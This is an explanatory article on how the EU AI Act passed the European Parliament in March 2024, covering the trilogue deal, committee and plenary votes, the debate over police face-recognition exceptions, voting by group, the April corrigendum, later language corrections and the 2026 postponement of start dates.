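# The European Parliament's adoption of the AI Act in March 2024

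## How the agreed text reached the plenary, and the committee vote of February 2024

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Negotiators had settled the text three months before the vote. National ambassadors accepted it on 2 February and two parliamentary committees did so on 13 February, which left the full Parliament little room to change it.

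### What the Act regulates and who makes EU law

The Act's rules grow stricter as the possible harm from a use of AI grows, up to outright bans. The banned uses listed in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the European Parliament's press release on the committee vote, include social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character), the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, predictive policing based only on profiling a person, and AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities.

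High-risk AI systems are legal but must meet requirements on, for instance, data and technical documentation. These are systems for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education, banking, border control and the courts, or safety parts of regulated products. Lighter transparency rules require clear labels on deepfakes, which are artificial or manipulated images, audio or video. Spam filters face essentially no new requirements. Separate rules require providers of general-purpose AI models, the models behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models have further duties.

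Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can normally propose an EU law. Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states' governments vote, can then amend it. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, both must approve the same text, and *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), a briefing by Parliament's research service, describes them as being on an equal footing. Under Article 294 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament goes first and adopts a position at first reading. If the Council approves that position, the law passes in Parliament's wording. If the Council wants changes, the text goes to a second reading and perhaps to a conciliation committee. These further stages can take many months.

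To avoid this, the institutions usually negotiate before Parliament completes its first reading, in closed meetings between Parliament, Council and Commission called trilogues. A successful trilogue ends in a provisional agreement, which is not binding until Parliament and Council have each approved it.

### From the proposal to the December 2023 deal

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to Council and Parliament documents. The official EUR-Lex timeline, *Procedure 2021/0106/COD COM (2021) 206*, gives the date as 22 April. The Council unanimously agreed its own version on 6 December 2022. In Parliament, the internal market committee (IMCO) and the civil liberties committee (LIBE) handled the file jointly. Each had a rapporteur, the MEP who steers a law through Parliament: Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, for IMCO, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal,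 for LIBE.

Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The most contested issue was remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces, without their active involvement. The Commission had proposed letting police use it live in public places in exceptional cases, such as the search for a missing person or a terrorist threat. The centre-right European People's Party tabled amendments to restore those exceptions, but the plenary rejected them, as the Brussels news service Agence Europe reported in *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. MEPs also voted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and schools. They wanted suppliers of general-purpose AI to assess and mitigate risks and to register their models before selling them in Europe.

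Parliament's vote in June 2023 did not complete the first reading. EUR-Lex classes it as a decision on amendments and enters Parliament's first-reading position only under 13 March 2024. Parliament was therefore still free to replace its June text with the one the negotiators agreed. It did so in a footnote to its legislative resolution *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

The first trilogue opened on the evening of the June vote. Three more followed, in July and October. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note of 26 January to the member states' ambassadors, gives the dates and results of each round. By the end of October the negotiators had agreed on support for innovation and on how to decide which systems count as high-risk. General-purpose models, governance, the bans and the rules for police remained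 open until the fifth trilogue, which ran from 6 to 8 December 2023. Agence Europe reported that these final talks lasted more than 37 hours, while other reporters said 36. The European Parliament's online overview, *Artificial intelligence act*, dates the deal to 9 December.

On policing, the governments got much of what they wanted. The December text prohibits police from using live biometric identification in public places, but with listed exceptions of the kind the plenary had refused in June. Identification from recordings, which Parliament had also wanted to ban, became a high-risk use subject to authorisation. The ban on emotion recognition now covered only workplaces and schools, with exceptions for safety and medical reasons. In return, according to the Council of the European Union, governments had to accept that data protection authorities, or bodies set up under similar conditions,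 would supervise high-risk systems in law enforcement.

Parliament did better on general-purpose models. It secured binding rules, the strictest of which apply to models above a computing threshold of 10^25 operations, lower than the 10^26 in the Council's mandate. The maximum fine for a banned practice is 7% of a company's annual turnover, as in Parliament's position, rather than the 6.5% in the Council's revised mandate.

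### The ambassadors' vote and the Council's letter

The December deal still needed the governments' consent, which was in doubt for several weeks. During the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy had asked for voluntary codes of conduct instead of binding rules on powerful models. They worried about burdening young European companies, above all Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, as Bertuzzi (2024) reported for Euractiv. All three governments received the deal coldly. The articles were closed by then, but officials spent January aligning the recitals, the law's explanatory preamble, with them, and governments used that work to press for changes. According to Mangin's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions*, several delegations were asking late that month about open-source models, exemptions and starting dates, and France and Germany reportedly wanted to return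 to general-purpose AI.

Belgium, which held the Council's rotating presidency, refused to reopen the text. It told the other governments to accept or reject the deal as a whole, and it kept to its timetable although France tried to delay the vote. According to Bertuzzi, France looked for allies but failed when Germany changed sides. On 30 January Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, announced that Berlin would support the agreement. The German objections had come from his liberal party, and its coalition partners did not share them. Italy also chose not to oppose the text, because it had no leading AI start-up to protect and held the G7 presidency. Blocking a law of this kind in the Council takes at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population, which France would struggle to reach without Germany. The French government was also divided. The economy ministry was critical,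 while the culture ministry wanted protection for rightsholders and the interior ministry liked the exceptions for police.

Accounts of what France received for its support differ. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* names a recital on business secrecy in the rules on copyright and a regular update of the threshold for models with systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that can come from the most capable models. Foo's Reuters report, *EU lawmakers ratify political deal on artificial intelligence rules*, adds a lighter administrative burden on high-risk systems. Yet the text of 26 January already obliged the Commission to adapt the threshold as technology changed and included a recital on trade secrets. A source told Agence Europe that there were few last-minute changes. France therefore seems to have won at most some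 wording in the January drafting, and otherwise assurances about how the Commission would apply the law. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) supports this reading. It reports that the ambassadors gave the Commission several additional tasks, and that Germany and France had asked for action on key practical questions.

The ambassadors on the Permanent Representatives Committee (Coreper), which prepares the Council's decisions, endorsed the deal on Friday 2 February 2024. Press reports describe the decision as unanimous, but the official minutes, the Council of the European Union's *Summary Record* (2024), contain no vote count. Under item 17, they record that the committee confirmed agreement on the text and authorised its chair to write to Parliament. They also list statements by Austria, Slovakia and the Commission. Austria raised concerns about data protection and consumer law in connection with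 the exceptions for police and remote biometric identification. Slovakia asked for clearer terms and for member states to be able to regulate non-professional uses of AI.

The chair's letter went out the same day. The presidency had set out its substance in a note of 26 January asking the ambassadors for permission to send it. If Parliament adopted the compromise text as its first-reading position, the Council would approve that position and the law would pass in Parliament's wording. The only reservation was that the lawyer-linguists, the EU staff who check that a law is legally sound and has the same meaning in every official language, could still revise the text.

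The condition attached to this promise shaped what Parliament did next. A majority of MEPs could still legally amend the text, for example to restore the full ban on live face recognition. But a substantive amendment would have released the Council from its undertaking, and governments that had given way reluctantly in January could have asked for new talks. With European elections due in June 2024, a second reading would have fallen to a newly elected Parliament, and the rapporteurs had aimed since June 2023 to finish within the current term. The letter also gave Parliament some protection against the French or another government changing its mind, although ministers still had to vote. The Council kept its word. In a note of 14 May 2024, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2024), its secretariat found that Parliament's vote matched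 the compromise and asked the ambassadors to recommend approval.

### The committee vote of 13 February 2024

In Parliament, the provisional agreement went first to the two committees that had handled the file. Rule 74(4) of Parliament's Rules of Procedure, in the version then in force, required the responsible committee to vote on a provisional agreement before the plenary did. The rule allowed only a single vote on the whole text, so committee members could approve or reject it but not amend it. A rejection would have stopped the agreement from reaching the plenary under this rule.

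IMCO and LIBE met together in Brussels on Tuesday 13 February. The draft agenda, the European Parliament's *Proyecto de orden del día* (2024), set aside half an hour from 9.30 and listed one legislative item, the electronic vote on the provisional agreement. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024), the result was on the screen at 9.43, with 71 in favour, 8 against and 7 abstentions. That is 83% support, close to the 80% in the June 2023 plenary, though the comparison is rough because the two bodies differ in membership. The rapporteurs had evidently kept their majority despite the concessions to the governments on policing.

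Parliament's press release gives the vote totals but no names. Two committee members from the Pirate parties publicly explained their opposition that day in the European Pirates' *Pirates don't support flawed AI Act* (2024). Marcel Kolaja, a Czech member of IMCO, welcomed the ban on social scoring and the stricter rules for software that monitors students during exams, but accused national governments of crippling the Act. He said the Pirates could not vote in favour, so they may have voted against or abstained.

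Patrick Breyer, a German member of LIBE, objected to the exceptions for live face recognition. He argued that European arrest warrants name more than 6,000 people for offences on the Act's list, so police could use the list to justify permanent surveillance of any public place. The text, however, requires police to get prior authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority and to limit each use in time and area. Breyer's objection is strongest if authorities routinely grant successive requests, and the Act's wording does not determine whether they will.

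In a short speech before the vote, Benifei called it a "historic day" and hoped that the law would open the way for a "human-centric model for AI all over the world", as Clark (2024) reported for the news service MLex in *EU's AI Act passes crucial parliament vote*. IMCO chair Anna Cavazzini spoke of an "overwhelming majority" and of "the first AI act in the world". Tudorache recalled the length of the negotiations and joked that "we did not deserve to suffer so much", according to Baccini (2024) in *A new decisive step for the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Benifei also told the committees that the work now had to move on to implementation.

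### Why the plenary voted in March

On the day of the committee vote, most reporters expected the plenary vote in April. Several sources in Parliament had confirmed to Baccini that it would take place during the short Brussels session of 10 and 11 April. Table.Media (2024) more cautiously wrote "in March or April" that morning. On 29 February, Parliament published a draft agenda that scheduled the vote for the session of 11 to 14 March, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) noted.

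The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the vote had been brought forward by a month to 13 March, but gave no reason. The most likely explanation is that the legal and language check was unfinished. The Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2024), dated 28 February, scheduled the lawyer-linguists' meeting to finalise the English text for 14 March, and the other language versions were to be based on that text. Parliament chose to vote first instead of waiting for the finished text, and to correct the wording afterwards through a corrigendum, a formal correction of errors in a text it has already adopted. In *European Parliament agrees AI Act* (2024), SCL expected final adoption by corrigendum before the end of the term.

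The last plenary session before the elections was in late April. Voting in mid-March left about six weeks for any correction, instead of the roughly two weeks that a vote on 10 or 11 April would have left. But the earlier date meant that MEPs would decide on a provisional version that had not yet been fully translated or checked, as Agence Europe pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) two days before the vote.

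## The plenary debate and vote of 12 and 13 March 2024

MEPs debated the AI Act in plenary in Strasbourg on the afternoon of Tuesday 12 March 2024. The next day they voted on a single amendment, number 808, which contained the whole text negotiators had agreed in December 2023. The text had not yet had its final legal and language check.

### One amendment, one vote

The European Parliament's *Výsledky hlasovania* (2024), the Slovak edition of the official result sheet, lists only one entry for the AI Act, amendment 808, which the committees responsible had tabled. The same sheet has dozens of entries for a law on toy safety, on which MEPs voted piece by piece. On the AI Act, they could only accept or reject the whole deal. They could not, for instance, keep the ban on social scoring and remove the police exceptions for live face recognition.

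The only way to reopen the text before that vote was for a political group to ask the plenary to vote on amendments to the original proposal instead of on the deal. The Left group tried this the same day on the European Media Freedom Act and lost by 56 votes to 535, with 18 abstentions. The result sheet shows no such request for the AI Act. Rejecting amendment 808 would have kept the procedure going, with Parliament's first reading still open to new amendments, but it would have released the Council from its promise to approve the text.

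At first reading, Parliament decides by a majority of the votes cast, and abstentions do not count. The AI Act received 569 votes for or against, so 285 in favour would have been enough. The Euro 7 regulation on vehicle emissions passed the same day by 297 votes to 190, although 297 is well under half of Parliament's 705 seats. At second reading, however, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to amend or reject the Council's position.

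### The rapporteurs' case

The European Parliament's verbatim record prints each speech in its original language. The English quotations from Benifei, Breyer, Ernst, Konečná, Voss and Hahn below are therefore the author's translations. The other members quoted from the debate spoke English.

Brando Benifei began his speech with the Act's bans, naming emotion recognition at work and in places of study, and systems that infer a person's ethnicity, religion or politics from biometric data. He told members that an algorithm would not be able to predict whether a particular person would commit a crime, and that employers would always have to inform workers about AI at work and involve the unions. As an example of discrimination, he cited software that sorts job applications and "systematically discriminates against women or non-white people". The Act addresses this problem with checks on data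 quality, cybersecurity and human oversight in sensitive fields such as medicine, the courts and employment.

Two of these claims went further than the text. The ban on crime prediction covers only assessments that rest solely on profiling a person or on their personality traits. Police may still use software to support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime. Kim van Sparrentak, speaking for the Greens, was closer to the wording when she promised that nobody would again be classed as a criminal "purely based on a calculation". Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but it does not give unions a say in the decision or cover other workplace AI.

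Dragoş Tudorache spoke less about individual rules. He argued that the Act had permanently attached "the fundamental values that form the basis of our societies" to AI, and that the harder task would be to turn the Act from "the law in the books to the reality on the ground". That meant making all the EU's new digital laws work together, connecting the EU's supervisors with their American and British counterparts, and promoting the European model abroad. At the end of the debate he answered "absolutely, yes" to the questions the negotiators had faced for three years, including whether they had found the right balance between protection and innovation and whether citizens had enough safeguards against abuse by governments.

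Many members praised the text and Parliament's negotiators (Agence Europe, *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence*, 2024). Petar Vitanov, for the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), conceded that the law probably had shortcomings but blamed the governments for them. He argued that Parliament had fought and that "It's the Council who is in debt with its citizens". Several members who wanted stricter limits on the police but voted for the Act made the same argument.

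### Surveillance and Article 5

Patrick Breyer of the German Pirate Party, who had attacked the deal in committee, asked members to imagine a Europe that scans faces everywhere on the principle of "one person wanted, everyone watched", software that automatically reports unusual behaviour to the police, and an algorithm that accuses people of lying when they talk to officials. He said the Act does not forbid governments any of these technologies, and that instead of preventing a surveillance state it "meticulously regulates how to introduce it".

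Two members of The Left made related objections. Cornelia Ernst, from Germany, welcomed the better protection of workers but said that Parliament's ban on live face recognition had been "hollowed out by a long list of exceptions" and that the Act lacked bans on AI in migration and border control. Kateřina Konečná, from Czechia, accused the EU of wanting to be first at any price and said it was "better to be second" than to tell the world that spying on citizens was acceptable. Clara Ponsatí, a Catalan independence politician who belonged to no political group, recalled that Spain had used the Pegasus spyware against Catalans and warned that the exceptions "open the door to hard-core authoritarianism". She blamed the Council for them, although the Commission had put similar exceptions in its original proposal. All three voted against the Act.

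Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green in Breyer's group, shared part of this criticism and would have preferred a complete ban on face recognition and a comprehensive ban on observing behaviour with AI. But he said the law was "better, much better, than no regulation at all" and made indiscriminate mass surveillance impossible.

Jean-Lin Lacapelle of the French National Rally counted the permitted police uses as a success for his far-right group, Identity and Democracy (ID). He listed the search for kidnapping victims, investigations into possible Islamist attacks and the fight against child sexual abuse images. He was also glad that Parliament had not obtained a ban on forecasting irregular border crossings. He and nearly all his French colleagues in the group voted in favour.

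The dispute turns largely on Article 5, which contains the Act's bans. It prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places unless the use is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- a targeted search for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing an imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
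- finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape, drug trafficking or armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, police may not use the technology until their own country passes a law allowing it. A country can allow fewer uses than the Act does, or none. Before using a system, the police must assess its effect on fundamental rights. Besides the limits on time and area, the European Parliament's summary of the adopted text lists a limit on the people covered and a ban on making a decision with adverse legal effects for someone based only on the system's output. In an urgent case, police may start before a judge or independent authority has approved the use, but they must request approval within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

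These conditions rule out the permanent, continent-wide scanning in Breyer's first example, so Lagodinsky was right to that extent. But a camera system can find a wanted person in a crowd only by checking the face of everyone who passes. Within an approved area and period, the Act therefore permits scanning people whom nobody suspects. How common this becomes depends partly on national laws. Ernst's "long list" also fairly describes the third purpose, since the 16 kinds of crime cover much of a criminal investigation department's ordinary work.

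The text of the Act supported Breyer on his other two examples. Article 5 contains no general ban on software that flags unusual behaviour, as Lagodinsky conceded. Its ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools. The Act classes lie detectors and similar tools for police and border authorities as high-risk systems, so they are legal if they meet the requirements.

Ponsatí's example shows a different gap in the Act, which does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for national security. The conditions in Article 5 would therefore not bind an intelligence service that uses face recognition only for that purpose. The many exceptions, including those for national security, were a main complaint in The Left's statement after the vote, quoted in Brussels Signal's *‘Digital enforcer’ Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024).

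The two sides mostly differed over what would happen without the Act. Before the Act, no EU law completely banned live face recognition by police, and rejecting the deal would not have created such a ban. Compared with that situation, the Act adds limits and leaves each country free to set stricter ones. Breyer and Konečná instead compared the Act with the full ban that Parliament had adopted in June 2023. They also feared that a European list of permitted uses would make the technology respectable and encourage governments to pass laws allowing it. Article 5 leaves that choice to national parliaments, so its text cannot show whether this fear was justified.

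### Bureaucracy and innovation

Centre-right and liberal members complained that the law might burden European companies. Axel Voss, a German member of the European People's Party (EPP), thought it would suit a leading AI nation, "but that is not what we are". He said Europe protected "everything and everyone" and lost some of the value that innovation creates, and he warned the EU against becoming the world's parking-ticket authority.

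He spent most of his speech listing fixes he wanted. He called for the new AI authority to clarify ambiguous wording and publish guidelines as soon as possible. He also asked for one interpretation of the rules across the EU, less overlap with other laws, and access to good training data, including personal data. He thought this access required adjusting the EU's data protection law. He said small and medium-sized companies would need a great deal of help.

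Svenja Hahn, who had negotiated for the liberal Renew group, judged the result by three demands she had made three and a half years earlier: promote innovation, strengthen civil rights and harmonise the single market. She approved of the definition of AI, which matches international usage, and of the clear division of duties between companies along the supply chain. She also welcomed regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which companies can test AI systems before selling them. But she said the remaining bureaucracy and unclear rules would burden small companies more than big technology companies, and that the Act "must not become a brake on innovation". On civil rights, she regretted that Parliament had not obtained a ban on real-time biometric surveillance, though it had secured important legal hurdles to its use.

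Dita Charanzová, a Czech member of the same group, was more optimistic. She said the Act gives guidance and sets limits but "does not and must not tie the hands of our companies". Commissioner Thierry Breton made the same point, telling members that the Act regulates only where there is a risk and that low-risk uses are by far the most numerous. Susana Solís Pérez, a Spanish liberal, put the share of low-risk uses at 80%.

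That share matters less to companies with high-risk products, which were the ones Hahn and Voss had in mind. The Act offers small firms some relief through priority access to sandboxes at little or no cost, as Rovana Plumb pointed out for the transport committee. But a sandbox helps a firm before it sells its product and does not remove the requirements that apply afterwards. Whether the law favours large companies would therefore depend a good deal on guidelines and technical standards that did not yet exist.

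Hahn and The Left both worried that large companies would benefit, but for different reasons. Hahn thought that heavy and unclear rules would help them, while The Left accused the governments of "rolling out the red carpet for Big Tech" with exemptions. Brussels Signal reported that Breton summed up the result online as "Democracy one, Lobby zero".

### How groups and countries voted

The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) lists each MEP's vote by name under amendment 808. The website HowTheyVote organises the same data by political group and country, and also lists the members who did not vote.

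| Political group | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 153 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 129 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 80 | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 58 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right-wing) | 38 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 41 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
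| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 | 8 |
| Non-attached members | 20 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| Total | 523 | 46 | 49 | 87 |

Of the 705 MEPs, 618 voted, and 85% of those supported the Act. The three largest pro-European groups, the EPP, S&D and Renew, supplied 362 votes in favour. The Act would have passed by 362 to 256 even if every other member who took part had voted against it, so these groups did not need the Greens or anyone to their right. No single national delegation could have stopped the law.

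Opposition was concentrated on the left. The Left cast 21 of the 46 votes against, though four of its members voted in favour. Four of the six Greens who voted against were Pirates, including Breyer and Marcel Kolaja. On the right, the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) split three ways. Nearly all its Polish members voted in favour, while the Spanish party Vox, the Czech Civic Democrats and the Flemish nationalists of the N-VA abstained.

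The abstentions followed national party lines more closely than European group lines. Thirty of the 49 came from those three parties, Italy's Five Star Movement and two German parties, the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) and the liberal Free Democrats (FDP). Polish members cast 43 of their 44 votes in favour, and French members 65 of 73. Czech members cast only 11 of 20 in favour, because the Pirates and Konečná voted against and the Civic Democrats abstained.

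Germany had the most abstentions of any country, 19 out of 85 votes, with 61 in favour and 5 against. Nine of the abstainers belonged to the AfD. Christine Anderson gave the party's reasons in *AI*, a statement to voters six days after the vote (Anderson, 2024). She feared that governments would use AI for mass surveillance and that too much regulation would make Europe lose technological ground. She called the text imprecise and flawed, but wrote that rejecting it would have meant abandoning regulation altogether, even for high-risk technologies. Lagodinsky's similar argument led him to vote in favour. Anderson's party colleague Markus Buchheit gave a different reason in a press release quoted by Brussels Signal. He thought the EU was too slow and bureaucratic for the task and wanted each country to make its own rules.

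Six more abstentions came from Germans in Renew, five of them from the FDP. They included Hahn and Jan-Christoph Oetjen, the vice-president who had chaired most of the debate. In Renew Europe's statement on the day of the vote, Hahn said she had wanted an even more innovation-friendly law, but that it mattered that developers now had a legal framework. She did not explain there why she had abstained, but her speech the day before suggests that bureaucracy and surveillance were both reasons. In January, Table.Media had reported that the FDP, led by Hahn, opposed the compromise on biometric recognition in public places. Voting against the Act may have been awkward for the party's MEPs, since Volker Wissing, an FDP minister in Berlin, had announced Germany's support for the deal.

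The other four German abstainers were Angelika Niebler and Marlene Mortler of the EPP, and Martina Michels and Helmut Scholz of The Left. Niebler and Mortler belong to the CSU, the Bavarian conservative party. Markus Ferber, also of the CSU, cast the EPP's only vote against. Monika Hohlmeier, another CSU member, voted in favour but later notified Parliament that she had meant to abstain. Dorien Rookmaker, a Dutch member of the ECR, corrected her vote from in favour to against. Parliament prints such corrections below the roll call for information only, so the official result remains 523 to 46. Parliament's index lists members' explanations of vote with item 8.2 of the minutes of 13 March.

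## From the vote to a law in force: correction, publication and start dates

The text that MEPs adopted on 13 March 2024 was not ready to publish. The copy attached to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2024) has a footnote in capitals stating that the text had "not yet undergone legal-linguistic finalisation". The law also had no number yet, and a recital on platform work cited another new law as "Directive (EU) 2024/…", with a note for the Official Journal to insert the rest.

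Any change of wording by the Council's ministers would have led to a second reading, so Parliament had to correct the text of its position before they voted. The translations mattered as much as the English because the EU publishes its laws in 24 official languages, and all the versions have equal legal force.

### Rule 241 and the April corrigendum

Parliament corrects adopted texts under Rule 241 of its Rules of Procedure, which the European Parliament (2023) applied in this form in April 2024:

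1. If Parliament agreed the text with other institutions, its President first seeks their agreement to the corrections.
2. The President refers a draft corrigendum to the committee responsible.
3. The committee examines the draft. It submits it to Parliament if it is satisfied that there is an error and that the proposed change can correct it.
4. Parliament announces the corrigendum at its next session. The corrigendum counts as approved unless a political group or a minimum number of MEPs asks for a vote within 24 hours.
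5. Parliament publishes the approved corrigendum in the same way as the original text.

If MEPs vote and reject the corrigendum, it goes back to the committee, which can propose an amended version or close the procedure.

Parliament published the AI Act corrigendum on 16 April, according to DataGuidance. The internal market and civil liberties committees met in Brussels two days later, from 9.00 to 9.15. Their draft agenda, the European Parliament's *ΣΧΕΔΙΟ ΗΜΕΡΗΣΙΑΣ ΔΙΑΤΑΞΗΣ* (2024), listed the corrigendum, the adoption of the agenda, the chair's announcements and any other business. The law fills more than 130 pages of the Official Journal, so the members must have relied on the lawyer-linguists' work rather than rereading the text.

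At the plenary session the following week, nobody asked for a vote, so there was no second roll call. Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of ‘AI Act’ approved by MEPs* (2024) dates the approval to Wednesday 24 April. The German internet industry association eco likewise explains in *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week* (2024) that the revised version counted as adopted because nobody requested a new vote.

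The Act's opponents had enough members to force a vote on the corrections. Rule 241 refers to a "low threshold", which Parliament introduced in January 2017. It is 5% of all members or one political group, according to AALEP's *General Revision of the Rules of Procedure in the EP*, a summary by an association of lobbyists. Five per cent was 38 MEPs in 2017 and 36 in the 705-seat Parliament of 2024. Forty-six members had voted against the Act in March, and The Left could have made the request alone. But Parliament's position of 13 March would have stood even if members had rejected the corrections, which is probably why nobody requested a vote.

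### What the lawyer-linguists changed

DataGuidance describes the corrigendum as correcting errors in language and numbering and bringing references up to date. The opening recitals give a fair idea of the work:

- Recital 1 sets out the law's purpose. The March version promised strong protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, then added "against the harmful effects of AI systems" after a long list, with no verb of its own. The published law has "to protect against the harmful effects", which repairs the grammar and leaves the purpose as it was.
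- Recital 9 leaves the rules on platform work untouched. The March version cited the directive containing them by its unfinished number. The published law refers to it by its subject, because that directive was still on its way through the procedure. Parliament adopted it on 24 April, the day Agence Europe reported the approval of the AI Act corrigendum.
- Recital 5, on the harm AI may cause, is identical in the March text and in the corrigendum version on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

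None of these changes alters anyone's duties. They come from only a few recitals, so we can't be sure the same is true of every article, but Rule 241 allows only the correction of errors, and the other institutions had to agree to each one. Readers can check a particular article by comparing Parliament's text, P9_TA(2024)0138, with PE-CONS 24/24, the version the Council approved. The bold italics in the March text mark changes from the Commission's 2021 proposal, not the later corrections. Sources also date the corrected version differently. On artificialintelligenceact.eu it is labelled 19 April, while DataGuidance gives 16 April as the publication date.

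The lawyer-linguists missed some errors. Recital 2 still refers to the values of the Union "enshrined as in the Charter", and worse errors remained in some translations.

### Council adoption, signature and publication

The national ambassadors approved the corrected text on 15 May 2024. They had received it for approval as an "A" item, which ministers normally pass without debate. The ministers for transport, telecommunications and energy adopted it in Brussels on 21 May, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2024). Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024) reports that the vote was unanimous, so France, which had tried to delay the deal in January, kept its word.

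Two formalities remained: the Presidents of Parliament and of the Council had to sign the law, and the Official Journal had to publish it. The Council of the European Union's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2024) had set out both steps a week earlier. The Presidents signed on 13 June. Legal references to the Act use that date, rather than the date of either vote, because it is part of the law's official title. The Official Journal published the law on 12 July.

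Under Article 113, the Act entered into force on the twentieth day after publication, which was 1 August 2024. Legal scholar Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* gives the same date. In April, Agence Europe had expected entry into force at the end of May. The two-month delay pushed back every later deadline, since they all ran from the date of entry into force.

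### Corrections to the published law

The April 2024 corrigendum changed Parliament's position before it became law. Since then the EU has corrected the published Act, one language at a time. The Council's Legal Service circulates a notice of these corrections, gives national governments three or eight days to comment, and sends the text to Parliament. Four such notices, dated between September 2025 and April 2026, do not change the English version.

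The longest correction is the Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025) of 17 September 2025, which covers nine languages. Much of it concerns vocabulary. The Spanish version gets a new word for deepfake, and the Hungarian version gets a new term for "serious incident", which required reprinting the whole article on reporting them. The Slovak and Swedish versions needed a correction to the computing threshold for the most capable models, apparently because 10^25 had appeared as 1025.

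The most serious error was in the German version, which omitted the word "nicht" (not) from the definition of a biometric categorisation system. The Act defines such a system as one that sorts people into categories by their biometric data, unless this is a technically necessary side function of another commercial service. Without "nicht", the exception became a requirement. Under a literal reading, a tool built specifically to sort people by race would have fallen outside the definition, and so outside the ban that depends on it. The Official Journal of the European Union (2025) printed the correction on 9 October, eight months after the ban began to apply.

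A Dutch recital had also lost its "niet" ("not"), so it said that the rules on publicly accessible places covered online spaces because they are not physical spaces. The Council of the European Union corrected it in a second notice in December 2025. The Czech text had made "users" instead of providers responsible for keeping a high-risk system's automatic logs until the Council's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2026) of 16 March fixed the error. A month later, the Council addressed stray lettering in a Spanish annex and two Dutch paragraphs that were both numbered 11. The Official Journal of the European Union published the Spanish correction on 4 May as *Corrección de errores del Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689* (2026).

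EU courts compare the language versions when they interpret a law, so a word missing from one version does not by itself change the rule. But a company that read only the German text could have misjudged its legal position for more than a year.

### The promised start dates and the real ones

Parliament's timetable, published on the day of the March vote and reprinted by EUbusiness, set start dates in months from entry into force. The Official Journal version replaced the months with calendar dates. Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113) — Final provisions* reproduces those dates as first published, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives them as amended in 2026.

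| Rules | Promised in March 2024 | Date in the law as published | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | 6 months after entry into force | 2 February 2025 | Original bans apply since that date; a new one since 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | 12 months | 2 August 2025 | Apply since that date |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | No separate date | 2 August 2026 | Apply since that date |
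| High-risk systems for listed sensitive uses | 36 months | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 36 months | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The press release said the duties for all high-risk systems would apply after 36 months, which was wrong or at least too brief. The law allowed that long only for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Systems for recruitment, education and the other listed uses had 24 months, a year less than the press release indicated.

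Brando Benifei had told the plenary that the bans would apply by the end of 2024. That would have required the Act to enter into force by the end of June, which still looked likely in April. But publication came seven weeks after the Council's vote, so the bans began to apply about a month later than Benifei had said.

The general-purpose rules began on time, but the Commission could not enforce them or fine a provider for another year.

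### The Digital Omnibus on AI

A corrigendum can only fix mistakes, so moving a start date requires a new law. The Commission proposed one on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before most high-risk duties were due to apply. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 and sent the proposal back to its committees for talks with the Council (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

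Parliament approved the resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It had the support of 65% of those voting, compared with 85% for the AI Act. The Council adopted the amendment on 29 June, and the two Presidents signed it on 8 July. On 24 July, nine days before the old deadline, it appeared in the Official Journal as the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The procedure took eight months, while the AI Act took more than three years.

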